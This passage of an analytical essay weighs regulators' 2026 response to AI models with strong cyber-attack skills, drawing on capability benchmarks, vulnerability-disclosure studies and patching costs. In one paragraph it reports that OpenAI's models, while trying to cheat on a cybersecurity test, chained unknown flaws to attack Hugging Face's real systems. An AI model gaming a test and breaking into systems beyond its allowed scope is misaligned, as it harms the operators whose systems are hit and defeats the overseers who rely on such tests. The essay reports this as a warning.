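A regulator's repeated warning adds evidence if the regulator would have been less likely to repeat a false claim than a true one, for example because its own experts had examined some of the flaws. If it would repeat a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.6, its warning raises p from 0.44 to 0.54. But outsiders often can't tell whether a regulator has checked the claim, and they couldn't tell whether the central banks that held meetings in April had done so.

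The same problem affects independent tests. Japan's Financial Services Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and APRA all cited AISI's test of Mythos. AISI was a better source than Anthropic, but all three agencies were citing one institute's test, which used networks without defenders. Mehta proposes weighting testing hours so that time spent on attack methods others have already exhausted counts for less. Readers could similarly give less weight to repeated warnings if regulators said where each one came from, as Claudia Plattner of Germany's BSI did when she said that her agency had talked to the developers but had not tested the model.

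### How far ahead was Mythos?

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on June 11. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, drew a trend line from early 2025, and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The index mostly measures how well models turn known flaws into working attacks, and some scores come from the developers' own reports.

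If the trend had continued without Mythos, models would have reached the same level around November 2026, and banks would have needed the same defences by then. So even a regulator that moved too early in April mostly brought necessary work forward by about seven months, which costs much less than doing unnecessary work. Rushed work can still be more expensive, especially when every bank is trying to hire the same engineers.

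The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI counted serious flaws published by 21 large organisations and found 142% more in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had also given its partners up to $100 million in usage credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. The programming library curl is a small test of this, because its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

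XBOW's tests also suggest that Mythos is better at finding flaws. The Decoder reports that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. XBOW used its own benchmarks, so outsiders can't check how well they represent ordinary software. XBOW's results and Epoch AI's review together suggest that Anthropic was right about a large advance in building attacks and probably right about a smaller one in finding flaws.

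### The firms that had the model

The most detailed study of what happened next, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), compared 13 firms in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules barred from using its models. It counted the flaws each firm disclosed every month from October 2025 to September 2026, then compared how much disclosures changed in the two groups after Glasswing began.

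The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 extra flaws per firm per month, compared with an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about four to 32 per firm per month, which is the most direct sign that access to Mythos helped. When Mosk repeated the comparison as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect.

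Anthropic did not choose its partners at random, though, and the Chinese firms are smaller and follow stricter disclosure rules. Mosk therefore also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms, and found an increase of only about 40%, which was weakly significant. He had to end this comparison in May because some of the 26 firms might have gained access after that. The increase relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months, so the short period may explain part of the difference. But the smaller figure may also be closer to what Mythos itself added, because the 26 firms, unlike the Chinese ones, could use public American models.

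Mosk's findings on attacks are less certain. Relative to Chinese firms, the share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. He calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, the number of exploited flaws did not change significantly, so the share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers were not using. If attackers use one of a firm's ten disclosed flaws, and later one of twenty, the share halves but its customers suffer just as many attacks. The data rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms, but not a moderate increase or decrease.

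Mosk's study supports the regulators' forecast more strongly than their remedy. Regulators expected software makers to publish many more fixes, and the makers did. The supervisory letters were meant to speed up the installation of those fixes, but Mosk can't observe whether customers installed them.

### The quieter launch of GPT-5.5

Anthropic had expected other developers to need six to 18 months to release a model with cyber skills similar to Mythos's, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on April 23, sixteen days after the Mythos announcement and with much less alarm. AISI published its test results a week later. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

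The table compares the two models on this and other tests. "Newer Mythos" means the later version that AISI received in May.

| Test | Mythos | GPT-5.5 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert-level tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% | The Decoder |
| Taking over AISI's company network, early Mythos | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Axios |
| Taking over AISI's company network, newer Mythos | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | AI Security Institute |
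| Completing AISI's industrial network, newer Mythos | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Epoch AI |
| CAISI's capture-the-flag problems | 65.6% | 70.5% | CAISI |
| Building attacks on 41 browser flaws | 57.2% | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Exploiting 898 real flaws | 157 | 120 | Max Planck Society |

GPT-5.5's lead on the capture-the-flag tests is small enough to be luck, and so are the differences on the networks, where each model had only ten attempts. Mythos has a much clearer lead at building browser attacks. Still, both models were far ahead of earlier ones, and the next-best model exploited only 15 of the 898 flaws. XBOW also found that GPT-5.5, when given more time, often matched or beat Mythos at a lower cost, which would matter to criminals paying for their own computing.

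A bank also has to consider who can use a model. In late April, only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos, while anyone could use GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's safeguards on. A criminal who got around those safeguards would have had a model close to the early version of Mythos, months before Anthropic expected one to be available. On the evidence regulators had by April 30, GPT-5.5 deserved at least as much concern as Mythos. The results for the newer Mythos came out only in May, so they can't explain why officials were more alarmed about Mythos in April.

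The emergency meetings in April were therefore largely a response to publicity. The American one took place before any outside institute had published a test. This doesn't make it a mistake, because a meeting takes little effort. But a regulator that relies on announcements to decide when to act will be slow to notice a dangerous model whose developer says little about it.

The written advice depended less on Anthropic. India's CERT-In named both Mythos and GPT-5.5 in its advisory, three days after GPT-5.5 launched, and the British authorities wrote in May about current frontier models in general. AISI later attributed the international warnings to both models. Although Mythos got most of the press attention, a bank that followed the advice would have been better protected against either model.

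Thorsten Holz, whose institute helped run the test on 898 flaws, told the Max Planck Society that Anthropic's warning was "probably both" a publicity stunt and a sign of real danger. He noted that Anthropic planned to go public in 2026, and that OpenAI had also warned about its GPT-2 model in 2019 before releasing it. A developer's past warnings are some of the best evidence a regulator has of how likely the developer is to raise a false alarm.

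Regulators had more reason to hurry once GPT-5.5 came out, because the head start that Anthropic had promised defenders was shrinking. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed AISI's company network test, according to UK AISI and CAISI. In August, Z.ai prepared to publish the weights of GLM-5.3. Axios reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of triggering known flaws. Epoch AI considers that test nearly saturated, meaning that top models already score about as high as possible, so the win is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is more capable. Its score on the 41 browser flaws is more worrying, since only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher among the models Z.ai compared.

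Firms thus had three or four months after the Mythos announcement before similar skills became much more widely available, rather than the six to 18 months Anthropic had estimated. The Reserve Bank of India's June 30 deadline fits that schedule. The British and Australian regulators set no deadline and asked for no reports, not even on how quickly firms installed urgent updates. Asking would have taken very little effort, so by the calculation above, they under-reacted by not doing so.

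### What attackers did with the flaws

The security company VulnCheck tracks which software flaws attackers use. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) identified 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI in the first half of the year. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for all flaws. The Decoder reports that Project Glasswing's more than 23,000 findings had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack. Garrity concludes that AI-assisted discovery has been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today" (quoted in The Next Web). CyberScoop (2026) reports that fears that such discoveries would lead to more attacks were unfounded, "at least so far".

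These figures show that attackers were not especially interested in the flaws defenders had found with AI, but not how often attackers used AI themselves. A researcher who finds a flaw with Mythos may credit the model in a public record, but a criminal who finds one that way keeps it secret, and when someone detects the attack, the record may not mention AI.

Other evidence on attackers is mixed. Among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from disclosure to first confirmed attack fell to 80 days, from 120 the year before. The intelligence company Recorded Future counted 215 actively exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 34% more than a year earlier, according to ThreatCluster's *Surge in Exploited CVEs and Malware Activity in H1 2026* (2026). VulnCheck counted 495 for the same period, so the total depends heavily on who counts. Half of that period came before the Mythos announcement.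 Recorded Future (2026) found that most AI-enabled attacks still used AI to add to existing methods, not to replace them with fully autonomous ones.

The July attack on Hugging Face was the clearest sign of danger. According to Epoch AI (2026), OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and combined at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. AISI had tested models on undefended practice networks, which left doubt about whether a model could attack a real company. This attack removed much of that doubt, although it did not involve a bank or a criminal.

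### The cost of acting

The most visible burden on firms was the number of security updates. The 21 organisations in Epoch AI's data published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June and about 2,500 in July, five times the monthly record before Mythos. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026* (Marinho, 2026) counts fixes for 418 flaws in a single monthly release. Sixty-two were critical, and attackers were already exploiting one.

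Most of this work would have existed without regulators, because software makers would have published fixes anyway. Regulators added pressure to install the fixes faster. This pressure is most useful for the one flaw already under attack, and much less useful for many of the other 417. The Australian Signals Directorate's first advice was to consider installing every update, whatever its severity. That was therefore probably an over-reaction for systems that are hard to update safely, even though attackers can combine minor flaws. Japan's Financial Services Agency gave better advice when it told banks to start with important systems that outsiders can reach.

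Severity ratings can help a bank decide what to fix first, but the bank should not rely on the model's own ratings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings in Anthropic's public ledger about five months into Project Glasswing. Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings as high or critical, while the software's maintainers put only 51.3% in those categories. Anthropic's contractors had agreed with the model far more often in April. The maintainers probably know better whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, though they may prefer not to call their own mistakes critical.

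Garrity also questions Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings are real. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws but 247 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. This comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic can withdraw a bad report much faster than a maintainer can fix a real flaw. The 247 are only 9% of the 2,736 findings in the ledger, which fits Anthropic's figure for now, but most of the others are still waiting for an answer. Garrity's company sells data on software flaws, so it has an interest in showing that Anthropic's data is unreliable. But he also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, while its ledger listed 202, which supports the complaint on Schneier on Security in June that there was "something fishy about the data".

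Either figure is small next to the 26,153 findings that Anthropic reported in total, fewer than a tenth of which had reached the maintainers. Progress was already slow on May 22, when Anthropic's dashboard, quoted in Openwall (2026), listed 1,596 flaws reported to open-source projects and 97 known fixes. Anthropic said that month that the constraint was now checking, disclosing and fixing flaws rather than finding them. Mosk found no such slowdown for flaws that were already public, but he did not measure undisclosed ones.

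This backlog limits how much regulators could achieve by telling banks to install updates faster, because a bank can't install a fix that doesn't exist. In the formula, the backlog lowers r. Measures that limit the damage from an unknown flaw, such as restricting staff access and practising recovery, don't depend on a fix. Nearly every regulator recommended them too, though the public discussion was mostly about updates.

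The best available figure for firms' spending is a rumour from Japan that preparations would cost several hundred billion yen. If this is $2 billion and the work avoids 5% of the loss from an attack, it is worth doing only if p × L is above $40 billion. If it avoids 20%, the threshold falls to $10 billion. A serious attack on Japan's largest banks could plausibly cost that much, but the case for spending billions is much weaker than the case for sending a letter. Some of the money also bought improvements that banks needed anyway, such as replacing software that no longer gets updates, so only part of it is a cost of reacting to Mythos.

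Warning fatigue is another possible harm, and it is harder to measure than spending. If a regulator sends an urgent letter after every announcement, firms can no longer use the letters to tell real dangers from false ones, and may reasonably begin to ignore them. Early signs in Australia suggested the opposite, as boards had become more engaged by the summer, but they had been through only one such alarm. A better test would be whether firms act on the fifth urgent letter as quickly as they did on the first.

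### Eight months without a disaster

By early December, no bank was publicly known to have collapsed or closed for long because of an attack with Mythos or a similar model. This is only weak evidence that regulators over-reacted, even if the defences made no difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a disaster within eight months was 10% if the claim was true and 2% if it was false. The chance of no disaster was then 90% or 98% respectively, so seeing none lowers p only from 0.86 to 0.85.

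The defences may also have worked. Glasswing firms fixed flaws that attackers could have found later, and banks closed connections they did not need. Anthropic kept Mythos from most potential attackers, so the months of restricted access could not show what would happen once many people could use it. The period from the summer onward is more useful to watch because similar capabilities became more widely available then.

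However, officials could use this argument to excuse any alarm. If a disaster would prove them right and a quiet year would prove nothing, no outcome could show that they went too far. It is fairer to judge them by results that could have gone against them. AISI could have found that Mythos was no better than Opus 4.6, and the number of published flaws could have stayed flat after April. Either would have suggested that Anthropic was exaggerating, but neither happened. The curl result and the maintainers' lower severity ratings did go against Anthropic, and are good reasons to doubt its broader claims about finding flaws.

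There are still no results for how models perform on the defended practice networks that AISI has been building, and those results matter most for banks. If the best models keep failing there, a supervisor could reasonably let well-defended banks slow their most expensive projects, and put more effort into the small suppliers those banks depend on.
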